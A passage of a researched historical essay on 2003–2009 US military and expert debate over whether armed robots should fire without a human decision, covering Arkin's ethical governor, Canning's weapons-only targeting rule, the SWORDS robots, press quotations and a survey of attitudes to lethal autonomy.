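3. The governor compares λ with a threshold, τ, which people set before the mission. If λ is too low, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
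4. The governor checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the shot.
5. It checks the obligations. The rules of engagement must positively require an attack on this target, or the robot holds its fire.
6. It looks for a weapon and a firing position that would destroy the target without doing too much other harm. The more important the target, the more harm it allows.

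The robot may therefore fire only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected harm is within the limit for that target. A robot with no obligations on its list would never fire.

In one of the team's test cases, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the drone identifies them as soldiers with 0.95 certainty. They are also inside the zone where it may attack, so the control software proposes to bomb them. But one prohibition applies whenever an identified target is close to a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counts as one. The governor blocks the attack at step 4, without checking the obligations, and reports which rule it applied. If the drone had found the same soldiers on an empty road in the same zone, the governor would probably have let it attack.

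In a second test case, the outcome depends on the details of step 6. An enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allows the attack. It starts with the most effective weapon, finds the least harmful position for that weapon, and tries a weaker one only if the harm is still too great, rather than looking for the least harmful attack overall.

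The drone was also carrying four Hellfire missiles. In the team's made-up figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and could hurt civilians 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance and could hurt them only within 20 feet. If the four shots were independent, firing all the missiles would have had a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, chance of destroying the convoy, and would probably have spared the taxi. An officer might reasonably prefer either attack, but the governor's designers had already chosen between them by setting the order in which it tries the weapons.

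In both cases, a person has given blanket approval for the mission and the kinds of target, but nobody approves the individual target. The robot makes the firing decision. An operator can also override some of the governor's rules, although changing the permanent ones, which represent the laws of war, takes two people's permission.

The team tested the governor only in a computer simulation. They also made the very large assumption that a robot could accurately distinguish lawful from unlawful targets and correctly estimate its own certainty. If the robot mistakes two men mending a ditch for men burying a bomb, with a certainty of 0.95, the threshold does not protect them.

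### "Let men target men"

John Canning worked for the Navy itself, as chief engineer of a division at Dahlgren. In his 2006 slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he wrote that under the existing approach to war "there is a requirement to maintain an operator" in the loop when a robot releases a weapon, so that it does not kill someone by accident. Canning wanted to get around this requirement. He complained that it in effect "welded" an operator to every armed machine, which ruined both cost and performance for anyone who wanted to use large numbers of them.

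His solution was to let machines target machines and "let men target men". Robots would automatically find and destroy the enemy's weapons. If the military needed to kill a particular person, such as a commander, an operator would take over by remote control. A "Dial-a-Level" setting would switch the robot between the two modes. Before destroying a weapon, the robot could use a loudspeaker or a non-lethal device to persuade the enemy to let go of it.

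Canning argued that Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot, the CAPTOR mine and the anti-ship Tomahawk had already set a legal precedent, since all of them attack "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". He also pointed out that anti-tank mines caused much less controversy than anti-personnel mines, which most of the world had turned against. This is a good point about public opinion, but a tank is large and has a distinctive shape, and none of his precedents searched for handheld weapons.

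The rule is much harder to apply to a man with a rifle. Canning quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who said that in many situations the military could target either the gun or the person holding it, and that "legally there's no difference". The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) concluded that a robot could decide by itself to destroy an AK-47, and that the death of the man holding it would count as collateral damage.

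Canning wrote openly that an enemy could abandon his weapon and live, or keep using it and die. A soldier who hears the warning, understands it and has time to obey has a real choice, but a frightened farmer who keeps a rifle for protection and doesn't know he has to put it down has less of one.

Canning also made a more far-reaching exception in the same presentation as the rule against targeting people. On a slide about protecting the robots, he suggested that they "Kill the source" of incoming fire, because "hostile intent is already established". The source of rifle fire is normally a person. Singer expected return fire to be one of the first exceptions to human control.

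The slides show that a Navy engineer wanted armed robots that could fire without a human decision, and that he had thought hard about how to get lawyers to approve them. But he was trying to persuade the Navy, which suggests that it had not yet agreed. Saying that the Navy already wanted such robots would have helped his case, but he reported that his superiors required an operator. His report is therefore some of the best evidence that human approval was the actual rule in 2006.

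### The Pentagon's safety study

In the same year, the Pentagon was studying how to make armed robots safe. Schaeffer (2006), a senior Pentagon engineering official who chaired the study's task force, explained in *Unmanned Systems* how it began. The board of directors of Future Combat Systems had asked whether proper procedures existed to keep armed unmanned systems safe on a battlefield shared by several services. The task force found that the services were working on the technology separately, with "no central leadership".

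Schaeffer's list of hazards included accidental firing, lost communications, enemies impersonating the operator, and difficulty recognising friendly troops and civilians. These are the worries of people who expect to field armed robots, but all except perhaps the last apply to remotely controlled robots as much as to autonomous ones.

That year, Singer attributed to a Pentagon safety group the idea of letting robots destroy weapons but not suspected combatants. This is so close to Canning's rule that the group may well have taken it from him. Schaeffer did not mention the idea in his March presentation.

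The study apparently led to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). Erwin's trade-press report *No accidents* describes the guide as the Pentagon's first comprehensive safety guidelines for unmanned vehicles that more than one service would use. Specialists from the services, NASA, industry and universities wrote it.

The specialists sometimes wrote "authorized entity" instead of "operator". They explained that as machines became more autonomous, a human controller "may no longer be a valid assumption", and that people might give up control to the machine completely. The entity could be a person or a "control element", and the guide did not require a human in the loop at any level.

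The guide is a forecast with safety advice attached, and probably was not a quiet decision to allow autonomous weapons. Safety engineers plan for machines that might be built, and rules that covered only remote control would have been useless for the first machine that went beyond it. The engineers also warned that a weapon without direct human control might hit a target that was no longer hostile, when a person would have noticed the change and held fire. Still, they evidently did not think that any policy ruled out machines without a human controller, or they would not have needed the new term.

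### Could a robot tell who was a civilian?

Noel Sharkey, the robotics professor who later ranked levels of human control, thought both Arkin and Canning had neglected the main problem. In *Killing Made Easy*, he argued that no robot could tell civilians from fighters, for three connected reasons.

One problem was the lack of a definition of "civilian" that a computer could use. A programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but then has to tell the computer what a civilian is. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as a person who does not belong to certain categories of fighter, and requires doubtful cases to be treated as civilians. A soldier can apply this using common sense, but it gives a programmer very little to turn into code.

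Even with a good definition, the robot would lack the information to apply it. Cameras, heat sensors and lasers could perhaps show that something was human, but not much else. Software that recognised faces in a laboratory worked badly on moving people, and British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

Finally, soldiers fighting insurgents without uniforms have to judge what people intend. Sharkey's examples were children forced to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead. Arkin's governor would block an attack on the second group only if they used a cemetery that it recognised, because it could not recognise a funeral.

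Picking out insurgents among civilians demands very high accuracy. Suppose that a village has 1,000 people, of whom 10 are insurgents, and that a robot correctly identifies 95 per cent of the insurgents and 95 per cent of the civilians. On average, it will flag 9.5 insurgents and 49.5 civilians (5 per cent of 990), so about five out of six people it flags will be civilians. With a stricter threshold, it would flag fewer civilians but miss more insurgents, and its makers would need a great deal of realistic test data to know where to set the threshold.

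Sharkey thought Canning's rule failed for the same reason, because a robot would have to tell weapons from other objects. He imagined a robot killing a little girl who pointed her ice cream at it to offer it some. He also asked what would happen if an enemy put weapons on the roof of a school.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin answered this kind of objection without naming Sharkey. He agreed that the problem was unsolved, but argued that robots should be compared with real soldiers, who often break the rules. In a 2006 survey by the Army Surgeon General's office, about 10 per cent of American soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

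He gave several reasons why robots might do better:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.
- It may eventually have better sensors than people do.
- It does not get angry or panic.
- It need not ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
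- It could watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

Most of these arguments support using robots or better software, but do not require a machine to decide when to fire. A remote-controlled robot can hold its fire just as well, a human operator can use data from better sensors, and a robot can report war crimes without being armed. The *Vincennes* is a stronger example for Arkin, because a program that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude would have caught the mistake, but it could have done so by warning the captain. An ethical governor that blocked a human operator's unlawful shots would offer many of the same benefits without handing the decision to fire to a machine.

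Sharkey responded differently to the survey, saying the money would be better spent on training and monitoring the troops. He also pointed out that a robot without anger has no sympathy or remorse either.

Arkin seems to have moved slightly towards his critics. His 2007 technical report ended with four "daunting problems", which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in a blog post, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). Telling fighters from civilians was not among them. By 2010 Arkin had added a fifth problem, developing software good enough at discrimination, "especially with regard to combatant-noncombatant status".

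Arkin and Sharkey disagreed more about future robots than about those of the time. Neither thought that a robot of 2009 could safely choose human targets in a village. Arkin believed that robots would eventually do this better than soldiers, which could be true even if Sharkey was right about the robots of the period. Sharkey had the better case about what the armed forces could responsibly have fielded then, and Arkin mostly conceded it.

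### Who fired SWORDS?

While Arkin was testing his governor in simulation, the Army had already sent three armed robots to Iraq. The robots, called SWORDS, were sent in 2007 and cost $200,000 or more each. Foster-Miller, a company near Boston, made them by fixing a remote-controlled gun mount to its bomb-disposal robot, the TALON. As far as anyone outside the military could tell, the three robots never fired a shot in combat.

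In its public statements, Foster-Miller assumed that an operator fired the gun, and mainly discussed whether the machine could ever move without an order. Ben Crispin collected these statements, along with earlier press reports, in a 2008 essay for the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons.

The question came up because of a remark by Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground equipment. When asked at a conference in April 2008 why the robots had been withdrawn from use, he mentioned an incident in which "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", and added that after something really bad it could take 10 or 20 years to try again. News sites soon reported that robots had turned their guns on American soldiers.

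Foster-Miller called the story an urban legend. It said that SWORDS had made no "uncommanded or unexpected movements" in Iraq or elsewhere during that period. It admitted three minor faults in earlier tests, which it put down to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that switched itself off to avoid overheating. As the manufacturer, it had an obvious interest in playing down such faults. But its denial also shows that it was not advertising a robot that decides for itself, since it treated any movement without a command as a defect.

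Bad radio links had sometimes delayed orders to earlier versions of SWORDS by as much as eight seconds. An operator who pressed the trigger on an insurgent might therefore have shot whoever was standing there eight seconds later. The engineers changed the robot so that it ignored any command that did not arrive at once. Michael Zecca, the programme manager, said they had also added switches to shut it down, so that "we can kill the unit if it goes crazy".

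Singer thought that lost radio contact would lead officers to let robots fire by themselves. When American engineers first faced this problem on an armed ground robot, they made the robot do nothing when it lost contact. This choice was easier because the robot cost far less than an aircraft and could not recognise an enemy. Crispin still expected radio trouble to increase the pressure for autonomy, because concrete walls block signals and American troops in Iraq used powerful jammers against roadside bombs.

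Sharkey repeated a special-forces joke that the SWORDS robot was the "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle", since fighters could wait for it to roll past, tip it over and take the machine gun. Practical concerns like this could explain why SWORDS did not fire in Iraq, so its not firing does not show that the Army had moral objections.

iRobot, Foster-Miller's main rival, was planning an armed robot of its own. Joe Dyer, who ran its military division, gave the selling point as "A robot can shoot second." This is a claim about safety for soldiers and civilians, and it works perfectly well with an operator on the trigger.

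### How much can an engineer know?

A contractor knows what a customer has ordered and may know what the official in charge of the contract hopes for, but can learn little from either about what commanders will authorise. Foster-Miller could say with confidence that the Army had bought a remote-controlled gun, and Arkin that it had paid for a governor. But when Arkin said that robots would take over targeting, he was making a forecast, as Singer was, though Arkin understood the technology better than Singer did.

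Colonel Lee Fetterman, who managed training and doctrine for Future Combat Systems, had used PackBots to search caves in Afghanistan and liked them. But Sharkey quotes him as saying, "Men should decide to kill other men, not machines." Fetterman was speaking for himself, but his view matched the programme's rule that robots needed permission to fire. No engineer discussed here named an officer of similar standing who said the opposite.

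Money affects this testimony in different ways. The belief that autonomous weapons are coming benefits a researcher with a grant to make them ethical, because the work then looks urgent. A company that sells remote-controlled guns benefits if people believe a human will always be in charge. The engineer MacIver called unmanned robots "the gateway technology to autonomous robots", but his military-funded work on robots that imitate animals gave him no special knowledge of the Pentagon's plans for weapons.

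Sharkey was independent of the Pentagon, but he was not neutral either. He was campaigning for international limits, and he sometimes claimed more than his evidence showed. He wrote that taking the human out of the loop was high on the agenda of all the American forces, citing a 2005 report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government. In the sentence he quoted, the committee urged the Navy and Marine Corps to "aggressively exploit" autonomous vehicles and learn from using them, but it did not mention firing, so a vehicle that maps a minefield by itself would satisfy the recommendation.

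The most believable statements are those that went against the speaker's interest. Canning wanted autonomous weapons but reported a requirement for an operator. Arkin had a project to promote, yet called his first steps very preliminary and wrote that he hoped nobody would ever need such robots. Sharkey acknowledged that all armed drones at the time had a human in the loop.

### Does paying for ethics show a wish to deploy?

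One can reasonably suspect that an army would pay for an artificial conscience only if it meant to build something that needed one. Arkin's project was titled "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment", and one of its aims was to help the military decide on the "most effective and appropriate usage" of robotic weapons. He also carried out an opinion survey for this purpose. The wording leaves some room for the question of whether to use such weapons at all, but it leans towards using them.

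Arkin's project was small, which suggests that the Army's interest was more modest. The Army paid for it from a budget line for basic research. The money supported three graduate students at half time, one undergraduate and a tenth of Arkin's time, or about two full-time people in all. The report carried the usual notice that its views were not Army policy. The Navy paid for similar work. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) examined the risks and ethics of such machines for the Office of Naval Research.

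An army might well have funded all this because it intended to field autonomous weapons, because it only wanted to know whether they could ever be lawful, or because it expected an enemy to build them first. We can therefore infer little from the grants about which reason applied here. They are good evidence that officials took the possibility seriously, which supports the research grade and no higher.

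Sharkey worried that officials could point to a robot with a conscience to calm political opposition while civilians went on dying, and that they might blame the machine for its mistakes. He also described a possible way around the legal review of new weapons. When the Air Force armed the Predator with Hellfire missiles, military lawyers decided that the combination needed no new review because they had already approved the drone and the missile separately. Sharkey feared that someone might use the same reasoning to put an approved gun on an approved autonomous robot.

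## What did officials tell the press, and do the quotations hold up?

Newspaper readers learned what the armed forces wanted from short quotations, often the same ones, and few ever saw the Pentagon's safety guides or research contracts. Two of the most repeated quotations came from Gordon Johnson, who led the team at Joint Forces Command that wrote *Unmanned Effects*, the study subtitled "Taking the Human Out of the Loop".

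In February 2005 Johnson told the *New York Times* that, according to the lawyers, nothing prohibited robots from making life-or-death decisions. He added that the military would not entrust a robot with such a decision until it was confident the robot could make it. The first remark is much more alarming without the second. It also seems to contradict Canning's account of a 2003 meeting, where Navy and Pentagon lawyers said they never expected to approve an autonomous weapon. Both could be right, because no treaty mentioned robots, but using a robot that cannot tell soldiers from civilians would still break existing law.

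Johnson may no longer have held the job by then. A reader who quoted him that month in a comment under Techdirt's *Dave, We Need To Bomb More, Dave* wrote that Johnson had led the command's robotics work in 2003.

### "These cowards in Baghdad"

In his other famous remark, about robots that return fire, Johnson said that "anyone who would shoot at our forces would die" and that "these cowards in Baghdad" would pay in blood for every shot. Singer repeated the remark in January 2009 without a date or source, but Johnson had made it by November 2003, when Lawlor (2003) interviewed him for *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article in the military electronics magazine *SIGNAL*.

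Johnson was describing a machine that did not exist but that he thought engineers could develop. It would locate a gunshot in a city to within one metre and fire back in a fraction of a second. If it got that close, he said, "it's killed the person who's firing". A bullet that lands a metre from a gunman usually misses him, so the robot would presumably need something explosive. That would also endanger bystanders next to him, whom Johnson did not mention in this passage.

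Singer combined this remark with another, in which Johnson doubted that enemies would "give up blood and guts to kill machines". In Lawlor's article, the second remark comes later, in an answer about how badly Americans take casualties. It applies just as well to robots that people fire by remote control, but the combined quotation reads like a single argument for automatic return fire. Singer also placed Johnson in "the Army's Joint Forces Command", although the command served all the armed forces.

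The study was modest. Johnson belonged to Project Alpha, a group set up in early 2002 to examine new ideas quickly in teams of three or four. The U.S. Navy's *FY 2004/2005 RDT&E,N Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2003) put the cost of all of Joint Forces Command's experiments at about $95.5 million for fiscal 2003. Johnson's team was still at work in August 2003, and its report existed by November, so Singer's date of 2005 is wrong. Retellings misstated the forecast from the start. The blog post *Robots on the Battlefield* (2003) carried a summary saying that autonomous robots might be the norm by 2005, just above a mention of the study's actual date of 2025.

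The forecast also covered more than robots that fight. Johnson called the robots "tactical autonomous combatants", but he counted everyone on a battlefield as a combatant, and his examples included supply vehicles and aircraft used only for surveillance. Others would clearly fight. He imagined giving them broad missions and letting them make decisions within rules of engagement programmed in advance, which amounts to blanket approval. In U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Military Robots of the Future* (2003), he said they would operate "with some limited human supervision", and that people would still have to help guide them.

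Johnson wanted such machines and wanted the United States to have them first. But he was campaigning inside the Pentagon because he thought it was not listening. In the same announcement he complained that "there's no one at the DoD level who has a clear vision" of where military robotics was going, and he wanted the department to create an office to provide one. His director, Russ Richards, expected the greatest hurdle to be "overcoming military culture", including its resistance to letting machines make decisions. Richards cited the Patriot missile system as proof that the armed forces already accepted some autonomy. Patriot batteries had shot down two allied aircraft four months earlier.

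The full statements by Johnson and Richards are good evidence that one small team wanted robots to fight with little supervision. They are also evidence that most of the people above that team did not want this or had not thought about it.

### Stone-cold killers or supply trucks?

John Pike, who ran the defence and intelligence website GlobalSecurity.org, held no official post. On 4 January 2009 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that the Army would field armed robots of superhuman intellect "within a decade". He argued mainly that robots would kill without the reluctance of human soldiers. For this he relied on the military historian S.L.A. Marshall, who had claimed in 1947 that most soldiers in battle do not shoot at the enemy, though Pike granted that Marshall's findings were controversial. Robots would "all be snipers", he wrote, and commanders could send them where any human would die.

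Even if Marshall was right, Pike gave a reason to want armed robots, but not necessarily robots that decide for themselves when to fire. A soldier who steers an armed robot from a safe distance may be much more willing to fire than one under attack, and Predator crews in Nevada had been firing missiles remotely for years.

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, replied the same day on the blog Opinio Juris, in *John Pike on "Stone-Cold Robot Killers on the Battlefield"* (2009). He thought Pike had the planners' aims backwards. In his view, the point of military robots at the time was "finding ways to replace everyone but the human shooters", for instance by having machines deliver ammunition, so that only the shooters would be in danger.

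Anderson was open in principle to letting robots decide when to fire. He compared firing decisions to medical diagnosis, where a machine may one day do so much better than a doctor that ignoring it would be malpractice. He could even imagine a future in which it was a war crime for a human, rather than a robot, to decide to fire, but he thought any such future was a long way off and might never come.

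His description fits the thousands of bomb-disposal robots in Iraq better than Pike's does, but it is not quite right either, because the Predator also took the shooter out of danger and the Army had planned armed ground robots that would have done the same. The armed forces still had a person decide when to fire, but that person no longer had to be on the battlefield. Neither writer quoted an official in these passages, so they were two informed outsiders disagreeing about what officials had in mind.

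### One wire story and its headlines

Pike appeared again in March, in a story for the McClatchy newspapers by Boyd (2009), *Pentagon Exploring Robot Killers That Can Fire on Their Own*. He predicted that autonomous armed robots would probably be operating by 2020. Boyd reported that the Defense Department was paying for studies of robots that could find and destroy targets by themselves, with software deciding whether to fire.

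That is accurate, and Boyd's reporting was more careful than the headline suggests. He pointed out that none of the roughly 5,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan was autonomous, and that armed ground robots needed a human decision before they fired. He quoted the Army's 2007 solicitation more fully than Singer had, keeping the words "also" and "under user-defined conditions". But he left out the Army's request that the final decision stay with the operator. He also put the quotation right after a line about Future Combat Systems, whose robots would have needed permission to fire.

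The most dramatic lines came from Arkin, who wrote that the pace of battle was pushing robots towards "making that final, lethal decision", because remote operators were running out of time to decide intelligently. This was Arkin's own forecast, and he had a project to justify, but it could sound like an Army finding because Boyd took it from a study that the Army had commissioned.

The most important quotation in *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems* (Gilmore, 2007) comes from Dyke Weatherington, then deputy director of the unmanned aircraft task force in the Pentagon office in charge of buying weapons. Presenting the new 25-year roadmap to journalists in December 2007, Weatherington said that a remotely controlled aircraft could not fight other aircraft effectively. "The requirement for that is a fully autonomous system," he said, and added that it would take many years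 to get there.

Of all the statements in the press, this comes closest to a serving official saying that the Pentagon would need a robot that fires without a human decision. Three things limit it:

- He was talking about air combat, where the targets are fast machines and a delay over a satellite link could be fatal. This is much nearer to Phalanx than to a robot in a village.
- By "requirement" he seems to have meant what the job would take. The Pentagon had not formally stated a need for such an aircraft.
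- "Fully autonomous" may refer as much to dodging and turning as to firing. An aircraft could fly the whole fight by itself and still need one permission to attack at the start, although Boyd took the remark to be about firing.

Weatherington was also modest about what his roadmaps could do. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*, he told reporters that an earlier one did not direct "anybody to do anything". His remark about autonomy still deserved more attention than Johnson's, because he held a senior planning post, spoke on the record at an official briefing, and said what the autonomy would be for.

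Other outlets kept the colourful parts of the story. A commentator signing as rkm posted, under *Here come killer robots*, a version whose headline rightly asked whether robot killers would "be allowed" to fire on their own. Arkin's university listed the story as *Pentagon Exploring Independent Robot Killers* (2009) and summarised it using only his forecast. By 8 April a blog had turned the studies into a prediction, *Military robots will soon be able to fire on their own* (2009). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The rise of the killing machines* (2009), a shortened version that ran on 19 April, kept the statement that people controlled every existing robot but cut Weatherington, leaving only Arkin, Pike and Sharkey, none of whom worked for the Pentagon.

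### "High on all the military agendas"

Sharkey's best-known statement became broader over time. In the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, he wrote that robots that make "their own decisions about lethality" were high on the US military agenda. His evidence was the same National Research Council sentence about naval vehicles, which did not mention firing. In August 2009, he told the BBC that the robots were "high on all the military agendas". Hartley reported the same words in *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* and cited the Air Force's new Flight Plan in support.

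The word "all" is hard to justify. In the newsletter, Sharkey listed China, India, Russia, Singapore and Britain among countries that increasingly used military robots, but a country can use robots without wanting them to choose targets. The armed border robots he mentioned in South Korea and Israel are better examples, though a person probably fired them.

Sharkey's judgement that such robots were "high" on the agenda is doubtful even for the United States, since deciding whom to kill was not among the four urgent missions in the Pentagon's 2007 roadmap. Yet Discover's *Killer Military Robots Gaining Independence* presented his judgement as a fact about the roadmap, saying in the magazine's own voice that robots making "their own life and death decisions" were high on the agenda. Scientific American, which also quoted Sharkey, was more careful and wrote that it was unclear how quickly senior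 officers would adopt weapons that took soldiers out of the equation.

Sharkey had some basis for his claim. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reports that he became aware of the threat in early 2007 and then spent six months reading Air Force plans, so he had probably read more of them than most of the journalists who quoted him. But he was also campaigning, and said openly that he was courting media attention because the subject worried him, which gave him good reason to exaggerate. He would have been right to say that such robots were *on* the American agenda, since planners were forecasting them and the Army had paid for some research.

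### The officials who said "always"

Officials told the press that people would make the decision to fire at least as often as they said the opposite. In August 2009, AFP's *Robots at the forefront of war* reported that American officials had promised people would always stay "in the loop" for any decision to shoot. AFP did not name the officials, so readers cannot check which weapons they meant or whether they had any say over those weapons.

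Officials tend to promise less in the denials that have a clearer source. When the Army was about to send SWORDS to Iraq, officials stressed that it was no autonomous killer robot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. That was true, but they were describing only one remote-controlled gun. General Fraser, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, used the present tense when he said in July 2009 that airmen were involved in every step.

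Two of the absolute statements come from Singer's essay. One is from Eliot Cohen, who said that people would *always* want humans in the loop, and who had left government by the time the essay appeared. The other is from an Air Force captain, who wrote in a service journal that there would still be a "man in the loop". The captain added that brave men and women would still face death and that people would always be needed to "fling their bodies across the sky". That passage defends pilots and has little to do with who decides to fire. A Predator crew in Nevada kept a human in the loop for every shot, but it would not have satisfied the captain.

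Ellen Purdy, who directed joint ground robotics at the Pentagon, was franker with AFP. Asked how an armed ground robot should work to obey the laws of war, she said, "Nobody has answered that question yet." She also said that "just because you can, doesn't mean you should". She could have cited a permanent rule if she believed there was one.

### Who was speaking?

The table sorts the speakers by the influence they had when they made their remarks.

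| Speaker | Post | Date | Weapon discussed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Fraser | Vice chief of staff, US Air Force | July 2009 | Air Force drones | Set policy |
| Dyke Weatherington | Deputy director, Pentagon drone task force | December 2007 | Future drones for air combat | Ran a planning programme |
| Ellen Purdy | Director of joint ground robotics, Pentagon | August 2009 | Armed ground robots | Ran a programme |
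| Gordon Johnson | Study leader, Joint Forces Command | 2003 and 2005 | Hypothetical robots, one of which returns fire | Advised |
| Ronald Arkin | Professor with an Army contract | Quoted March 2009 | Future robots | Advised |
| Eliot Cohen | Scholar, formerly at the State Department | Quoted January 2009 | None in particular | Commented from outside |
| John Pike | Director of GlobalSecurity.org | January 2009 | Army robots that shoot like snipers | Commented from outside |
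| Kenneth Anderson | Law professor | January 2009 | The same robots | Commented from outside |
| Noel Sharkey | Robotics professor | August 2009 | Robots that choose whom to kill | Campaigned |

Of the officials quoted, only Fraser set policy, and he described current practice. Most of the bold predictions that robots would or would not fire without a human decision came from people who had no power to bring about what they predicted.

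Some officers who did run programmes were enthusiastic about robots but did not mention autonomy in firing. Colonel Bruce Jette, who was introducing new robots to the Army, said in 2003 that the Army was "aggressively looking at applying robots in all future operations", as Strange Horizons reported. He also said that he would not mind writing to iRobot to say that its robot had died and to ask for another. These remarks fit a PackBot destroyed by a bomb just as well as a robot that fires on its own, though a reader who already believed that the Army wanted killer robots could easily take them as confirmation.

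The press also relied on a small group of people. Boyd quoted five people by name, and only Weatherington was a serving official. AFP also named five, and only Purdy was a serving official. The others included Singer and Thomas Adams, the retired officer who had made his case in 2001. AFP took Adams's words from Singer's book. A newspaper reader in August 2009 could therefore have thought that Adams's warning was a new one about a current trend, and that two experts had reached it independently, when Singer had quoted Adams.

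Johnson's path was similar. He began by leading a tiny team that complained of having no backing at the top. Five years later, in Singer's essay, he was explaining how such autonomy "soon comes to be viewed as not only logical but quite attractive", but the quotation doesn't show who viewed it that way. Singer concluded that autonomous armed robots "make too much sense to the people that matter". The last person he quoted was an unnamed Special Operations officer, who thought such robots inevitable but was frightened of them. The officer's view supports Singer's forecast that these robots will come, but the fear counts against his explanation that they make sense to the people who matter.

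### A rule, a habit or reassurance?

Noah Shachtman, the *Wired* editor, laughed at the official line that "man will always stay in the loop". He told Singer that people repeated it so often that it sounded like brainwashing, and compared it to the phrase that hypnotised soldiers recite in the film *The Manchurian Candidate*. He said the repetition "helps keep people calm that this isn't the Terminators".

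Shachtman's second reason was that shooting and blowing things up is what the armed forces are for, so "no one is eager to say outsource that to a bunch of machines". If he was right, officers who promised human control meant it, since they were also protecting their own work.

Some rules were real. Future Combat Systems required its robots to get permission, and Canning complained to other weapons specialists about a requirement to keep an operator. Officials who only wanted to calm the public would have had no need to impose that requirement on their own engineers.

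A general rule against machines firing without a human decision is much harder to find. In 2009 the Air Force asked political and military leaders to settle whether machines should be able to make lethal decisions, which suggests that no rule already forbade it. Phalanx and Patriot could already fire by themselves, so they would have violated any rule that covered every weapon.

For drones and ground robots, "convention" is probably the best word for the practice of having a trained operator make the final decision. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Four… three… two… one… I am now authorized to use physical force!* used that word, and raised the question of whether the practice would survive once human reactions became too slow. Every armed drone and ground robot that American forces were using at the time followed the convention, but a convention can fade without anyone repealing it.

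The word "always" was therefore the weak part of the officials' claim. In 2009, an official could truthfully say that a person made every decision to fire a Hellfire missile from a Predator, and could add that nobody had asked to change this. But no official could bind a secretary of defense 15 years later, who might face an enemy that jammed every communications link.

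## What did soldiers and policymakers say when surveyed?

The press repeatedly turned to a small group of experts, few of them serving in the military, but the Army had paid for a survey of several hundred people as part of the same project that produced Arkin's ethical governor. Moshkina and Arkin (2007) analysed 430 usable responses in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, with 127 from people with military experience, 69 from people with policymaking experience and 234 from people who had done robotics research. Another 116 people had none of these backgrounds and represented the general public.

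### Soldier, extension or autonomous robot

Moshkina and Arkin asked every respondent about a human soldier, a robot that acts as an "extension" of the soldier controlling it, and an autonomous robot that controls its own decisions, including those about lethal force. Their definition of an autonomous robot left open whether a person could still stop it, so it covers robots with a human on the loop and robots with a human out of the loop.

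The following year, Moshkina and Arkin printed the exact questions in a paper on the roboticists. One set asked whether it was "acceptable" to use each of the three in six roles: crowd control, sentry duty, guarding prisoners, hostage rescue, reconnaissance and direct combat. A second set asked whether it was acceptable for each "to take human life, in a manner consistent with the existing laws of war". It covered open war and covert operations, abroad and at home.

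On average across the six roles, 85 per cent of all respondents accepted a soldier, 73 per cent a robot acting as an extension of a soldier, and 51 per cent an autonomous robot. Among those with military experience, the figures were 87, 79 and 55 per cent. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for these three options in the same order.

| Group | Number | Employ in military roles | Take human life |
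|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 430 | 85 / 73 / 51 | 68 / 56 / 33 |
| Military experience | 127 | 87 / 79 / 55 | 79 / 70 / 44 |
| Policymaking experience | 69 | 92 / 82 / 62 | 81 / 71 / 45 |
| Robotics research | 234 | 86 / 74 / 53 | 65 / 54 / 31 |
| General public | 116 | 80 / 70 / 43 | 64 / 49 / 25 |

The average of 51 per cent overstates how acceptable autonomous robots were as fighters, because it includes reconnaissance, where 85 per cent accepted them, and sentry duty, where 73 per cent did. Without those two roles, the average falls to about 38 per cent. For direct combat, 40 per cent accepted an autonomous robot, compared with 68 per cent for an extension and 81 per cent for a soldier.

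The questions about taking life bear more directly on whether robots should fire without a human decision. Half of respondents with military experience accepted an autonomous robot that kills in open war on foreign territory, but only 29 per cent accepted one that kills in covert operations at home.

People with military experience were more willing than the public to let an autonomous robot kill, but also more willing to let a soldier kill. When control passed from a soldier to the robot itself, acceptance fell by 26 points among people with military experience and 24 points among the public. People with military experience seem to have been more accepting of force in general, and there is little sign that they particularly favored autonomy.

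Moshkina and Arkin also asked who would be responsible for a lethal mistake by a robot. If a soldier controlled the robot, 85 per cent of the military group held that soldier significantly responsible, 60 per cent held senior commanders responsible and 35 per cent the robot's designer. If the robot was autonomous, there was no controlling soldier to blame, and the figures rose to 71 per cent for commanders and 72 per cent for the designer, while 33 per cent blamed the robot itself.

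In the military group, 60 per cent agreed that a robot could refuse an unethical order from a human, and 27 per cent disagreed. Policymakers were the least likely to agree, at 49 per cent. (A caption in the survey report lists the military group as the least likely, but the report's table contradicts it.) Moshkina and Arkin concluded that people cared more about a robot behaving ethically than about it staying under human control. But someone could consistently want a robot to be able to refuse an order to attack and also want it to need permission before it shoots.

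### How much can 127 people tell us?

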